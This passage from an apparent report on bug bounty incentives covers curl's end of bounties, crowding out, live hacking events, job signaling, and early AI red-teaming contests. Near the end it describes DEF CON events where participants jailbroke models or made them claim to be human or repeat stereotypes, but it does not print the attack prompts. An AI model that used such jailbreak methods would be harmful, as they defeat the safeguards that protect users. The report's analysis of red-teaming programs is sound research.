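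It is also unclear how many of the earlier junk reports were submitted for money. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programs that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. In the year before curl's decision, the number of reports to curl increased sharply, while the numbers for the other programs stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. If bounties alone had attracted the junk reports, those programs should have received many more of them too. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation but left open why curl suffered more than others.

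Other changes make the figures hard to compare. When curl ended the bounty, it said it would continue to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who submitted AI-generated junk. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, to give its maintainers a rest. Stenberg says the project has become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so a lower confirmation rate later in the year would not necessarily mean worse reports.

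At most, curl's experience shows that people will send many valid reports for free when AI does much of the work. If each finding still took a skilled person two weeks, far fewer might arrive.

The curl project also still offers recognition by publishing each confirmed vulnerability with a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of known flaws. These entries have become valuable to companies that sell AI security tools. One such company, AISLE (2026), said in a press release that its system found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities in curl's October release. In the same press release, AISLE calls curl a stronger signal of its abilities than its total of 500 CVEs. A mention by curl is advertising for such a company, and is probably worth more to it than the old bounty.

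People who want recognition have much the same reason to exaggerate as people who want money. In October, Stenberg (2026) complained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that reporters were eager to treat every minor discrepancy as a vulnerability. Around 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg. He can't ignore real but trivial vulnerabilities, because the CVE program has an appeals process and someone else would issue the CVE number. To spread the work, curl decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public from October 26.

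Stenberg predicted in January that curl's best reporters would still report vulnerabilities. The totals don't show whether the same people stayed, which is what matters for retention, because newcomers with AI tools could have replaced them all. But the project has published many of its old reports, so a researcher could count how many people who sent a confirmed vulnerability in 2024 or 2025 sent another after the rewards ended.

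### The case against working for thanks

Hunters objected to unpaid work before most companies had bounty programs. At the CanSecWest security conference in March 2009, Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov launched a campaign called No More Free Bugs. They argued that software companies paid employees and consultants to find flaws but expected outsiders to do the same work for free, sometimes at the risk of a lawsuit. Outsiders could also sell the flaws they found to other buyers.

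Yahoo became the standard example of thanking researchers badly. In 2013, the Swiss security company High-Tech Bridge reported several flaws in Yahoo's websites and received $12.50 for each, as credit in a company shop that sold T-shirts and mugs. After widespread mockery, Yahoo's security director, Ramses Martinez, said he had started by sending people T-shirts as a personal thank-you, which he paid for himself. Yahoo soon replaced the vouchers with bounties of $150 to $15,000, a change he said the company had already been planning.

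Ryan Ellis, who co-wrote *Fixing a Hole*, and Yuan Stevens extended the criticism to programs that do pay. In *Bounty Everything* (2022), they attacked bounties as gig work, in which the organization pays only for results and the hunter bears the loss when a search fails. As Akgul and colleagues note, they did not measure how common the resulting problems were, but the later interviews lend some support to their criticism.

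Nine interviewees described uncertainty about payment. One went days or even weeks without finding a bug and called this "kind of depressing". Another thought he could earn over $150,000 but said the money came in too irregularly to rely on. Five said this uncertainty kept them from hunting full-time, and four held full-time jobs elsewhere for stability.

A larger bounty only partly answers this criticism, because it raises the reward for success but leaves failed searches unpaid. Seven interviewees thought payment should reflect effort as well as the outcome. A grant paid before the search starts would do that better, though the organizer would risk paying for weeks of unsuccessful work.

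Some hunters don't feel exploited, however. Five interviewees considered merchandise enough compensation, and three were content with a boost to their reputation. One sometimes looked for programs that pay nothing because flaws are easier to find there. If people with day jobs choose to spend their evenings this way, and know what they will get, it is hard to say the program has wronged them.

The contentment of hunters who work for a T-shirt only partly justifies not paying them. Their willingness may make it easier for a company to refuse to pay someone who needs the money. People who can't afford unpaid work are also less likely to be interviewed. And merchandise ranked last among the ten benefits in the larger survey, so the hunters who accept it may not be typical.

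Who asks for the free work also matters. A hunter could reasonably help curl for nothing but expect Yahoo to pay. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, had paid curl's rewards, and Stenberg says the project needs more money for developers. Yahoo had revenues of over $4 billion a year. A report to either one protects many users, but free work for Yahoo also benefits its shareholders.

Burbano's wage experiments suggest another risk, because the best workers gave up the most pay when they heard about a good cause. A program that cited its purpose to justify lower bounties might therefore get its largest discount from the hunters who contribute most. It would be fairer to explain the purpose without lowering the bounties.

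### When a small payment is worse than none

Yahoo's $12.50 may have been worse than a simple thank-you. Economists call it crowding out when payment weakens people's existing reasons for doing something. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave students in Israel 50 questions from an IQ test. All the students received a flat fee for coming, and some were also offered a payment for each correct answer.

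| Payment per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 US cents) | 23 |
| 1 shekel | 35 |
| 3 shekels | 34 |

The tiny payment produced worse results than no payment, while the larger ones produced better results. In a second experiment, high school students went door to door collecting for charity. Those who kept 1% of what they collected brought in much less than unpaid volunteers. Those who kept 10% brought in more than the 1% group but still less than the volunteers.

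A simple model shows how this could happen in a bounty program. Suppose that helping for free is worth *m* to a hunter, that any payment reduces this by *c* because the work now feels like a transaction, and that the bounty is *b*. Then

value when unpaid = *m*
value when paid = *m* − *c* + *b*

Payment increases the hunter's motivation only if the bounty (*b*) is greater than the value of the satisfaction that payment takes away (*c*). If reporting a flaw to a hospital gives someone as much satisfaction as $200, and payment would cut that to $50, the loss is $150. A $100 bounty would then make the hunter less willing to help, and a $500 bounty would make them more willing.

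This may be why the T-shirts and the vouchers had different effects. Martinez's T-shirt was a gift, and its price hardly mattered, but a voucher for exactly $12.50 looks like Yahoo's estimate of what the work was worth.

Most bounties are far larger. HackerOne's average of $1,090 would exceed *c* for almost anyone who could count on receiving it. But at the 14% success rate GitHub reported for 2017, a bounty of that size would be worth only about $150 per submission. Hunters may not think this way, however. They may respond to the published amount and feel insulted only when it is small.

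Crowding out may also be uncommon in bounty programs, because it requires a motive that money can displace, and many hunters join because they expect to be paid. HackerOne's finding that reports fell after programs cut their bounties doesn't test for the effect, because those programs still paid. A proper test would offer some hunters a small bounty and others only thanks, for the same kind of flaw. The effect seems most likely at an organization with a cause people care about and very little money, such as a charity offering $20 a report.

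Another study by Gneezy and Rustichini, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), suggests that lost goodwill may be hard to recover. When some day-care centers began fining parents who picked up their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could now buy. They kept coming late after the centers dropped the fine. By analogy, hunters who once helped for free might not do so again if a program paid them and then stopped.

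The reports that curl still receives are somewhat reassuring, but AI has made reports so much easier to produce that they are a poor test. A charity that can afford only token payments would therefore be safer starting with thanks, safe harbor and a good explanation, then adding bounties once it can pay enough for hunters to take them seriously.

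## Community events

Community events, the fourth item on Levermore's list, range from local meetups to several days of hacking at a company's headquarters. Live hacking events are the best documented kind. At these short events, invited hunters test a sponsor's systems, often beside its engineers. Hunters find serious flaws there and tend to speak warmly of the experience. It is much harder to tell whether they keep reporting flaws for longer afterwards.

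### How a live hacking event runs

The sponsor or platform picks the guests for a live event, largely on past results. In 2025, HackerOne had a category for hunters who had never attended one, but even they needed a reputation of at least 5,000. A valid report with an average bounty earns 22 points, so reaching that score would take more than 220 such reports.

Hunters normally start work before they travel to an event. HackerOne's traditional format is a two-week lead-up followed by two or three days together in one city, according to luke's post *Live Hacking Events* on the company's blog. Okta, which sells login software, was one of five sponsors of a 2018 event in Las Vegas. Its post *Hacking Achievement, Unlocked* (2018) explains that preparation began three weeks ahead to give hunters time to build a testing environment.

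Microsoft allowed even longer for the first Zero Day Quest, in 2025. Under its published rules, invited hunters could submit reports from March 3 to April 3, with a gathering in April at the company's campus in Redmond, Washington. Certain kinds of flaw earned a bonus of 20% to 100% of the normal bounty. Microsoft also ran timed challenges, emailing hunters the login details. In one, the first person to read a protected document from outside the organization that owned it would win $100,000.

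In Redmond, the hunters worked on challenges, held technical discussions with Microsoft's security teams and went to social events, according to Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025). Having engineers in the room should speed up triage, since a hunter can demonstrate an attack in person instead of exchanging messages about it. Microsoft still normally didn't pay for duplicate reports, though it might pay something if they contained new information.

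### What hunters value about meeting

Events can offer hunters belonging, collaboration, faster feedback and prestige, but hunters can get some of each elsewhere. In the interviews for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, 22 of the 24 hunters described a community that shares information, much of it over social media. A hunter who can message a blog post's author and get an answer is part of a community without attending an event.

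Eight interviewees had made professional contacts that helped their careers, and five of those eight had found people to hunt bugs with. Seven valued the social side, and two said contact with others made working alone less isolating. But five said what hunters share isn't always useful, and one complained of "a few too many trolls". Akgul and colleagues warn against treating these counts as percentages of all hunters, because each interviewee had time to discuss only some topics.

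In-person events seem mainly to give hunters a sense of belonging. One hunter said that "people seem to recognize you, and everyone wants to be your friend". In the larger survey, hunters ranked platforms' efforts to build a community seventh of 13 platform features, just ahead of perks such as merchandise and funded travel. In the first survey, 11 of the 56 hunters had listed those efforts unprompted, compared with 12 who listed easy payment.

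People who have attended live events describe similar benefits. Brad Schlintz, a former software developer who now hunts while traveling the world, counts meeting people at the 2025 Zero Day Quest among his favorite experiences in bounty work. Microsoft's *How Brad Schlintz built a life of freedom and impact* (2025) describes him putting names to faces and talking through bugs with engineers. A hunter with 11 years' experience told Salesforce that its engineers had clarified complex details at an event, which helped him find flaws. Unlike ordinary feedback, which arrives only after the report, this kind of help comes during the search and can keep a hunter from wasting a day on a dead end.

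Companies choose which participants to quote, so an account that a hunter published himself is useful. A hunter known as raptor described the 2025 event on the blog of Humanativa, an Italian company. He liked the people most, followed closely by the "constant pampering" and high-quality gifts. The event included a baseball game, a massage parlor and a closing ceremony at Seattle's Space Needle. He also wrote that the chosen targets didn't particularly suit his skills.

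### What Zero Day Quest 2026 produced

Microsoft's second Zero Day Quest began with an online round open to everyone, from August 4 to October 4, 2025. The company paid 50% extra for critical flaws and certain other high-impact ones, then invited up to 45 researchers to Redmond in spring 2026. They qualified either by earning the most in the open round or by having more than one valid report and a major cloud or AI award in the previous year.

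According to Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2026* (2026), hunters from more than 20 countries, from high school students to college professors, took part in the live event and helped find and fix more than 80 high-impact flaws. Over the whole competition, hunters submitted almost 700 reports and earned $2.3 million. These totals include the two-month online round, so they greatly overstate what the 45 people at the live event achieved there.

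Zero Day Quest is also small compared with the rest of Microsoft's bounty work. In the year that included the event, Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 hunters, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. The event accounted for about 11% of that money, and the number of places on the trip to Redmond was at most 8% of the number of hunters paid. Even if every guest stayed in the program twice as long because of the trip, the total number of active hunters would hardly change. The effect on serious findings could be larger, since the guests are some of the program's best contributors.

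### From a productive event to better retention

Many of the guests were already hunting for bugs in Microsoft's products. Zhiniang Peng, who took part in Zero Day Quest, had been reporting flaws to the company since 2016 and had been credited with hundreds of CVEs, according to Microsoft's *The research never stops* (2026). A hunter called Wouter was already one of Microsoft's Most Valuable Researchers when he qualified for the 2026 event (Microsoft's *The bugs pick you* (2026)). As with invitations to private programs, comparing these guests with uninvited hunters would make the event look more effective than it was.

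Comparing guests' output before and after an event could make the event's effect look too weak. Hunters often qualify because of an unusually good period, and their output usually falls somewhat afterwards. For example, a high school student named Dylan filed 20 reports in one summer, after only six in all the time before, and later came third in the 2025 event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's youngest security researcher started collaboration with the company at just 13*. If he had filed ten reports the next summer, the event might seem to have halved his output, when he had merely returned to a more normal pace.

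The bonuses complicate matters further because they give hunters a reason to hold back findings. Suppose someone finds a flaw worth $10,000 shortly before a period in which Microsoft pays double. Reporting it immediately earns $10,000. Waiting earns $20,000, unless another hunter reports it first. If *p* is the chance of that happening and *b* is the bonus as a fraction of the bounty, waiting pays better on average when

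(1 − *p*)(1 + *b*) > 1, or *p* < *b* ÷ (1 + *b*)

With a 100% bonus, the hunter gains by waiting if the chance of losing the flaw is below one half. The threshold is one third with a 50% bonus and one sixth with a 20% bonus. Any reports that hunters delay raise the event's total, lower the total for the weeks before it, and leave users exposed in the meantime.

Events can still help. Peng specialized in Windows, but many others at the event were working on Azure and other cloud services, so he had to learn those quickly to compete. A hunter who knows a second system has more places to look and is less likely to run out of ideas. Learning one seems a more lasting reason to stay than the hospitality, although an organizer could provide much of that learning through training. Nearly 100 hunters attended the training sessions for the 2025 event, about twice the number of places in Redmond.

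Schlintz qualified for both the 2025 and the 2026 event, so he evidently remained active. But he also ranked fifth on Microsoft's annual list, and he likes the work because it is challenging and his earnings have no upper limit. That would be enough to explain his return even without the event.

Raptor's case is more interesting because he had already stopped reporting to Microsoft. He reported more than 50 flaws in Azure products between January and April 2024, then quit after disagreements and "some frustrating exchanges" with the company's security team. Microsoft still invited him because of his earlier ranking. He enjoyed the event and believed he had made real friends among the staff. If hunters like him started reporting again after an event, that would be better evidence that events retain researchers than reports from people who had never stopped. He doesn't say in his post whether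 he did. Microsoft might have kept him reporting by replying better in 2024, without paying to fly him to Seattle.

A company can also undo the goodwill quickly. In May 2026, soon after the second event, Microsoft published a blog post that critics took as a threat of legal action against people who publicize unfixed flaws in its products. The post earned Microsoft the "lamest vendor response" award at the Pwnie Awards, held annually at the DEF CON hacking conference (This Week in Security's *Microsoft wins 'lamest vendor' at Pwnie Awards 2026 for threatening security researchers*). Any hunter could read the post, whereas at most 45 people had attended the event in Redmond.

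Events may affect retention most before they take place. To qualify for Redmond through past awards, a hunter needed a major one within the previous year, so anyone hoping to go back had to keep working. HackerOne similarly warns in *Live Hacking Event Invitations* that attending one event does not guarantee an invitation to the next. The chance of an invitation could motivate many more people than the event can hold, but it could also discourage those who narrowly miss out, especially if this happens every year.

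A sponsor could measure the effect of attending an event by drawing lots for the last few places. Suppose 20 hunters with similar records enter a draw for ten places, and a year later nine of the ten who attended are still reporting, compared with seven of the others. That difference could easily be chance. If the sponsor repeated the draw for five years and the proportions held, 45 of 50 guests would still be active, compared with 35 of 50 others, which would be fairly strong evidence of an effect. Some of the gap might still come from hunters who stopped reporting because they were disappointed to lose the draw.

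Hackathons, where teams build software together over a day or two, are a natural comparison, but a follow-up study bears on retention only if it counts the people who remain active, not just the projects that teams continue. The two counts can differ because a team might abandon its project the next morning while all its members become regulars, or one member might continue the project alone for years.

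### Travel, visas and local events

Inviting hunters based on past success excludes most of them, and travel requirements exclude some of those who qualify. For 2026, Microsoft covered economy airfare up to $2,000 for international trips and $750 within North America, but not baggage fees. Guests had to get their own visas, and Microsoft would not book a flight until they had all their documents. Anyone who couldn't travel on the approved dates risked losing the invitation. In 2025, minors had to bring a parent or guardian.

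The visa rule probably matters most. In Akgul and colleagues' second survey, 64 of the 159 hunters lived in South Asia, more than in any other region, and most people there need a visa to enter the United States. Microsoft paid hunters in 64 countries in the year of the event, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026), while the live event drew people from just over 20. That gap is weak evidence of exclusion because 45 guests could not have represented 64 countries. The number of hunters who qualified but could not come would be better evidence.

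Taking part online removes these obstacles. In 2025, some of the selected hunters joined the live event remotely, and HackerOne's 2022 guide allowed for virtual invitations. Remote guests can get the same targets and bonuses, and perhaps a video call with an engineer. Dinner with other hunters is harder to replace, and of all the benefits, belonging seems to depend most on meeting in person.

Local events let hunters meet without a long flight. HackerOne directs new hunters to activities in their region and to local ambassadors (HackerOne). A larger event, announced for June 20, 2026 in Madrid, combined a free job fair, a day of talks for €12 and a live hacking session for €50. In the session, experienced hunters could show their skill and others could learn the methods as they went, according to El lado del mal's *Feria de Empleo Ciberseguridad & Bug Summit con Hacking en Directo* (2026).

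| | Zero Day Quest, open round | Zero Day Quest, live event | Madrid hacking session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Anyone, online | Up to 45 invited hunters | Anyone with a ticket |
| Cost to the hunter | None | Visa, baggage and any airfare above the limit | €50 and travel to Madrid |
| Targets | Microsoft's cloud and AI products | Microsoft's cloud and AI products | Open-source projects |
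| Rewards | Bounties, with 50% extra for the most serious flaws | Bounties, with 20–100% extra for certain flaws in 2025 | A share of €5,000 for the most critical findings |

The Madrid prizes went to the most critical findings, which again favors experts. But the organizers also promised a certificate for every validated flaw. A beginner who finds nothing still spends a day watching how better hunters work.

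However, a beginners' event with open-source targets can create work for maintainers who aren't there. Fifty newcomers could send a volunteer maintainer more reports in an afternoon than the project normally gets in a month, and many would be wrong. An organizer could agree on the date with the maintainers and have experienced hunters check each report before it is submitted. Newcomers would then also get an explanation in person the same day.

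## Job opportunities

The organizers of the Madrid event combined a job fair with a hacking session, presumably because many hunters hope their work will lead to a job. Platforms' own surveys suggest that many hunters have this hope, but don't show how many of them found jobs.

Job opportunities are the last item on Levermore's list, and the only one that can lead hunters to stop participating when they get what they wanted. Their effect on retention depends on how much more work hunters do in the hope of a job and how much they cut back once they have one.

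### Why a record of valid reports can impress an employer

Employers can't easily tell a good security tester from someone who interviews well. Economists, following Michael Spence's work in 1973, use the word "signal" for something an applicant does that reveals a hidden quality of this kind. A signal works only if it costs much less for people who have the quality than for people who don't:

cost to a skilled person < value of the job < cost to an unskilled person

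Suppose a job is worth $20,000 more to an applicant than the next best option, and every applicant values an hour of free time at $30. A skilled hunter needs 200 hours to find five serious flaws, while an unskilled one needs 1,500. Ignoring bounties, finding the flaws costs the skilled hunter $6,000 in time and the unskilled one $45,000. Only the skilled hunter gains by finding them, so an employer who sees five flaws on an applicant's record can be fairly confident that the applicant is skilled. If AI tools cut the unskilled hunter's time to 500 hours, the cost would fall to $15,000. Both hunters would then build the record, and the employer would learn little from it.

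*Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) uses this idea to help explain why programmers write software for free. As *What Makes Geeks Tick?* (Xu, Nian and Cabral, 2014) summarizes the argument, people have more reason to signal when their performance is visible, depends strongly on effort, and is a good guide to talent.

Anyone can see public rankings and published reports, but some of the best-paid bounty work takes place in private programs, where an outsider may see only a score. Hunters don't seem very troubled by this. Restrictions on publishing ranked 14th of 16 challenges in the survey for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*.

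Effort is also less closely tied to results in bounty programs than in open source. A programmer who works for two weeks will normally have written some code, while a hunter may have nothing.

The employer also needs to know that the applicant did the work on the record. A hunter who uses a pseudonym can log in to prove that the account is theirs. It is harder to show who did the work if several people shared the account or an AI agent found the flaws. Skill at running agents may be worth paying for, but it is a different skill from finding flaws without them.

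Finally, the record has to be informative. In the earlier example, Ines gained more reputation than Tom by sending many minor reports, so an employer who looked only at that score would pick the wrong person for a job that involves finding critical flaws. Scores on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, have a similar problem. *Is Reputation on Stack Overflow Always a Good Indicator for Users' Expertise? No!* examined more than 93,000 of the site's high-reputation users and found that reputation does not always indicate expertise, according to the IEEE Computer Society. A published report is better evidence than a score because the employer can follow the hunter's reasoning.

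### A career in general, or a job with the program's owner

A hunter may want a job with the company whose systems they test, or a record that will help them find work anywhere. Akgul and colleagues asked about both. Careers in general ranked sixth of the ten benefits of hunting, while career opportunities with the company behind a program tied for 11th of 15 reasons to choose that program. The worth values, 0.091 and 0.027, belong to different groups, so only the ranks can be compared.

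When choosing a program, a hunter would rate its scope above the chance of a job there about 85% of the time. In the first survey, three of the 56 hunters mentioned such jobs unprompted, while 11 mentioned careers in general.

A record built at one company is useful when applying to another, so career prospects may keep people hunting without keeping them in any particular program. Few hunters look for job vacancies at the organizer when choosing a program, although a handful may care about them a great deal.

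People who lack other credentials probably have the most to gain. In the second survey, 73 of the 159 hunters had no degree, though many were young enough to still be studying. An employer who would normally reject such an applicant might reconsider after reading three good reports.

### Does a good record lead to better work?

Finifter and colleagues wrote in a 2013 study that successful independent researchers rise to the top, "where a full-time job awaits them". Levermore quotes this in the report for Rethink Priorities and presents it as a hypothesis. A few stories of companies hiring bounty hunters wouldn't establish it either, because we would also need to know how many equally good hunters applied and weren't hired.

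Open-source software offers better data. *Economic Returns to Open Source Participation* (Hann, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) examines whether contributors to Apache, a group of projects best known for its web server, earned more as a result. Apache's members promote each other through a series of ranks after reviewing both their code and less tangible contributions. A single contribution earns the lowest rank. Committers rank higher, and members of a project's management committee rank higher still.

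The team collected the wages of 147 contributors in the United States between 1999 and 2002. They compared each person's wages across years, which rules out explanations based on fixed traits such as intelligence. They also controlled for education, work experience, job changes and type of employer.

| Change in a contributor's record | Associated change in wages |
|---|---|
| More lines of accepted code | Practically none |
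| Lowest rank | No significant change |
| Committer | +14% |
| Management committee or higher | +29% |

Contributing more code did not raise wages by itself, but promotion to a higher rank by other experts seemed to. Hann and colleagues suggest that employers can read the code but find it hard to judge, so they rely on the rank instead.

The comparison can't rule out other changes during the study. A programmer who became a better leader in 2000 might have received both an Apache promotion and a raise, even if the employer had never heard of Apache. The sample was also small. *All Are Not Equal* (Hann, Roberts and Slaughter, 2013), a later study that followed contributors for six years, put the increase at up to 18%. It also found a further reward for people who managed Apache projects and had paid jobs in IT management.

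The returns to bounty work are probably smaller for most hunters. A reputation score is mainly a tally of outcomes, so it is more like a count of accepted code than a promotion by people who know the hunter's work. Apache's higher ranks also reflect an ability to persuade and lead others, which someone who hunts alone has little chance to show. A recommendation from the engineers who handled a hunter's reports might be closer to an Apache promotion.

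Some evidence also suggests that employers use public records. *Career Concerns As Public Good* (Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck, 2024) cites a survey in which recruiting managers considered GitHub activity a stronger signal of technical ability and motivation than a resume. It also cites Amanda Pallais's 2014 study of oDesk, a marketplace for freelance work, which found that detailed public records of performance improved workers' later employment there, especially for the inexperienced. A specific public comment on one good report could therefore help beginners in bounty programs long before they have a high score.

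### Before and after a new job

If people contribute partly to find work, they should contribute more while they are looking for it and less once they have found it. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck tested the first prediction with about 22,900 GitHub users who moved to a new location between 2015 and 2021, around a third of whom also changed jobs. Because moving can disrupt routines, they compared people who moved for a job with people who moved for other reasons.

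Open-source developers who moved for a job were about 12% more active during the job search. Some of the increase came from people contributing for the first time. The effect was smaller for people who joined large firms, and absent for those who joined big tech companies. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck estimate that signaling to employers accounts for about 5% of all open-source activity, assuming people stay in a job for three years.

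The extra work also seemed less useful to other users, who bookmarked and copied the projects less often. It tended to use programming languages associated with high pay. A hunter looking for a job might similarly prefer a flaw that would make an impressive blog post to one that puts more people at risk.

Xu, Nian and Cabral studied what happens once people find work. Their 2014 draft describes 780 American Stack Overflow users who changed jobs with a gap of no more than a month. These users had profiles on a linked careers site, where employers could pay to see their contributions.

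A new job leaves less free time, so a fall in activity after starting one wouldn't show that career hopes had been the motive. To separate the two explanations, Xu and colleagues compared answering questions, which earned users reputation points, with editing other people's posts, which didn't. Both take time, but employers are more likely to be impressed by the answers. The draft compared activity in the second, third and fourth months before the new job with activity in the first three months after it.

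The version published in 2020, also called *What Makes Geeks Tick?*, reports that activity that earned reputation fell by 23.7% after people got a new job, while other activity fell by 7.4%. The difference of about 16 percentage points is an estimate of how much the career motive had contributed to the activity that earned reputation.

Part of this fall may be the end of a temporary surge. If people who normally write 100 answers write 12% more while job hunting, a return to normal would be a drop of almost 11%. The 12% comes from a different site, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a program shouldn't treat all of the decline as a loss of regular work.

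More important for retention, these users still did about three-quarters of their earlier reputation-earning work. That figure may be too optimistic for bounty programs. The draft included only people who were active around the time of the job change, which may have left out some who stopped. Looking for a flaw can also take all weekend, far longer than the ten minutes it can take to answer a question. On the other hand, everyone studied had a profile on a careers site, so they probably cared more about finding work than the average user.

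Many hunters could fit bug hunting around a job. About 80% of respondents to Akgul and colleagues' second survey spent less than 20 hours a week on it, and some of the interviewees already had full-time jobs. But a hunter who tests software all day for an employer may not want to do more in the evening, and some employers restrict outside work.

Levermore argues that AI safety bounties could train people who later work for auditors or on red teams, the groups that test a system by attacking it. A program designed for that purpose might count a hunter's departure for such a job as a success. It would then need to judge itself by the number of people it trains, since its retention rate would fall as more of them left for these jobs.

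### A program that hires its best hunters

A company that hires from its own program is likely to lose more reports than the Stack Overflow figures suggest, because employees normally can't claim bounties from their employer. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what it might lose and gain.

Suppose a program has 100 active hunters who send 400 valid reports a year. The best two each send 30 and spend 500 hours searching. At the end of the year, the company hires both for $150,000 each. Each now works 1,800 hours a year, half on searching for flaws and half on triage and repairs.

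| Per year | Before hiring | After hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports from outside hunters | 400 | 340 |
| Hours the two spend searching | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Flaws the two find as staff | 0 | 54 to 108 |
| Hours the two spend on triage and repairs | 0 | 1,800 |
| Cost of the two, at $1,090 per bounty | $65,400 | $300,000 |

The two will find 108 flaws a year if they keep finding them at the same rate. If their rate halves because they have already found the easier flaws, they will find 54, slightly fewer than they reported as hunters. The main gain would then be their 1,800 hours of other work, which could shorten the wait for everyone still sending reports. The company pays much more in total but gets 3,600 hours instead of 1,000, so the cost per hour rises only from about $65 to $83.

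The program can replace the 60 lost reports by recruiting. If 40% of newcomers send valid reports, and those who do send an average of three in their first year, each newcomer adds an average of 1.2 valid reports and the program needs 50 newcomers. They will also create work for the triage team. If only a quarter of their reports are valid, the 60 valid ones will come with 180 invalid ones.

Replacing the two people is harder. If one newcomer in 100 eventually becomes as good as they were, the program needs 200 newcomers a year to keep hiring two a year. With 50, it would maintain its number of reports for a while but find someone worth hiring only every other year. The program also has to recruit early, because a newcomer who needs three years to become that good can't fill a gap this year.

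The loss may be smaller than 60, since other hunters would find some of the same flaws. The hope of being hired could also encourage those who remain, but they would need to send about 18% more reports to make up the difference. If 20 of them wanted a job at the company and together sent 120 reports a year, they would add only about 14 reports even if they all worked 12% harder throughout the year, as the GitHub users did while job hunting.

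If another company hires the two hunters and they keep reporting in their spare time, their output might fall by 23.7%, as on Stack Overflow. The program would then lose about 14 reports a year instead of 60. It would gain no staff but pay no salaries. A program that mainly wants reports may therefore do better to help its hunters find work elsewhere, for example by writing references and letting them publish their reports, than to hire them. But if the new employer forbids outside testing, the program loses all 60 reports without gaining any staff.

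## AI bounty programs and contests so far

Most AI bounties have been contests that lasted a weekend, a month or until the next model came out. Organizers usually report how many people took part and how many attacks worked, but not how many participants came back, so the best clues about retention are how people responded to what each program offered.

### Two early trials

In summer 2021, Twitter invited outsiders to look for bias in the algorithm that cropped photos on its site. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the top prize of $3,500 by showing that the algorithm favored faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. The winners got public credit at the DEF CON hacking conference, but Twitter held no second round. It dismissed most of the team behind the contest in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

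OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest was less focused. Entrants sent in examples of problematic answers from ChatGPT. An internal panel gave equal weight to whether an entry clarified risks in ordinary use, was novel, and suggested new ways to collect feedback from more people. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits for its models. An average entry therefore had a 1.3% chance of winning and was worth about $7 in credits.

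One researcher told Levermore, for the Rethink Priorities report, that no entry had given OpenAI's researchers a valuable new insight, though some added examples of known problems. The researcher mostly blamed mistakes in setting up the contest, and would in future ask each entrant for a portfolio of examples pointing to one specific issue. OpenAI had not published the entries by 2023, so the people who submitted the other 1,480 could not compare their work with the winners' and would have had little idea what to do differently if they tried again.

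Entrants who wanted to continue also had no obvious paid program to join. When OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI offered safe harbor to people who reported such issues through a separate form, but paid only for some academic research.

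### Two summers at DEF CON

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON could attack models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each person had 50 minutes at one of 156 computers to make the models misbehave, for example by claiming to be human or repeating stereotypes. Each success earned 20 to 50 points, depending on difficulty. The organizers hosted 2,200 sessions, according to Foreign Policy's *Inside the White House-Backed Effort to Hack AI* (2023).

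The winner completed 21 challenges for 510 points, an average of 24 each. Most of these must have been near the bottom of the points scale, so the ranking rewarded speed at easy tasks, much as a reputation score can reward minor reports.

Some people got back in line to play again, so fewer than 2,200 people took part. The repeat players evidently enjoyed it, but replaying a 50-minute game over a weekend is far easier than returning to a bounty program for a year. The organizers and companies planned to release their findings the following February, six months after the event.

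The 2024 event was closer to a real bounty program. Its target was OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. In two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024). Unless people worked in teams, at least 295 participants filed none.

Judging was difficult because one bad answer may only reflect a model's normal failure rate. The judges therefore wanted evidence of a systematic flaw, meaning that the model regularly failed to behave as its documentation claimed. They asked whether each problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation.

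Most reports failed the first check, usually because they showed one example of a known kind of failure. Many participants came from security, where one working attack is often enough to prove a flaw. The judges responded on the first day by adding a $50 award for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. They stopped paying $50 for individual jailbreaks at the end of that day because people had sent in so many.

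The judges first refused one security engineer's single examples, which frustrated him, then paid him for some under the new tier, then excluded the type of attack he relied on. After several discussions with them, he learned to demonstrate general failures and won two $500 awards, plus $1,000 for the best body of work. Another $350, equal to seven of the small $50 awards, brought his total to $2,350, almost a third of the money paid out.

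McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without both the early $50 awards and the later push toward a higher standard. They ran the program and had no comparison group, so this is their impression of one person. Still, it is plausible and fits the Wikipedia experiment in which newcomers who received an award stayed more active. His conversations with the judges may have mattered as much as the money, since they taught him what would count.

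Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that OLMo's documentation seemed to endorse using the model for legal advice. The researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes got it wrong, and the organizers changed the documentation during the event. In a security program, by contrast, a bounty hunter may wait months to see whether a report made any difference.

Fast, personal feedback took a lot of staff. The judges treated each report as a small peer review, volunteers helped participants improve their drafts, and the team in effect ran a help desk. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without this in-person help. They also say Bugcrowd's reputation system, which gives hunters access to more programs as their record improves, helped motivate people to submit, so some participants were working toward better opportunities in ordinary security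 bounties.

### Gray Swan's Arena

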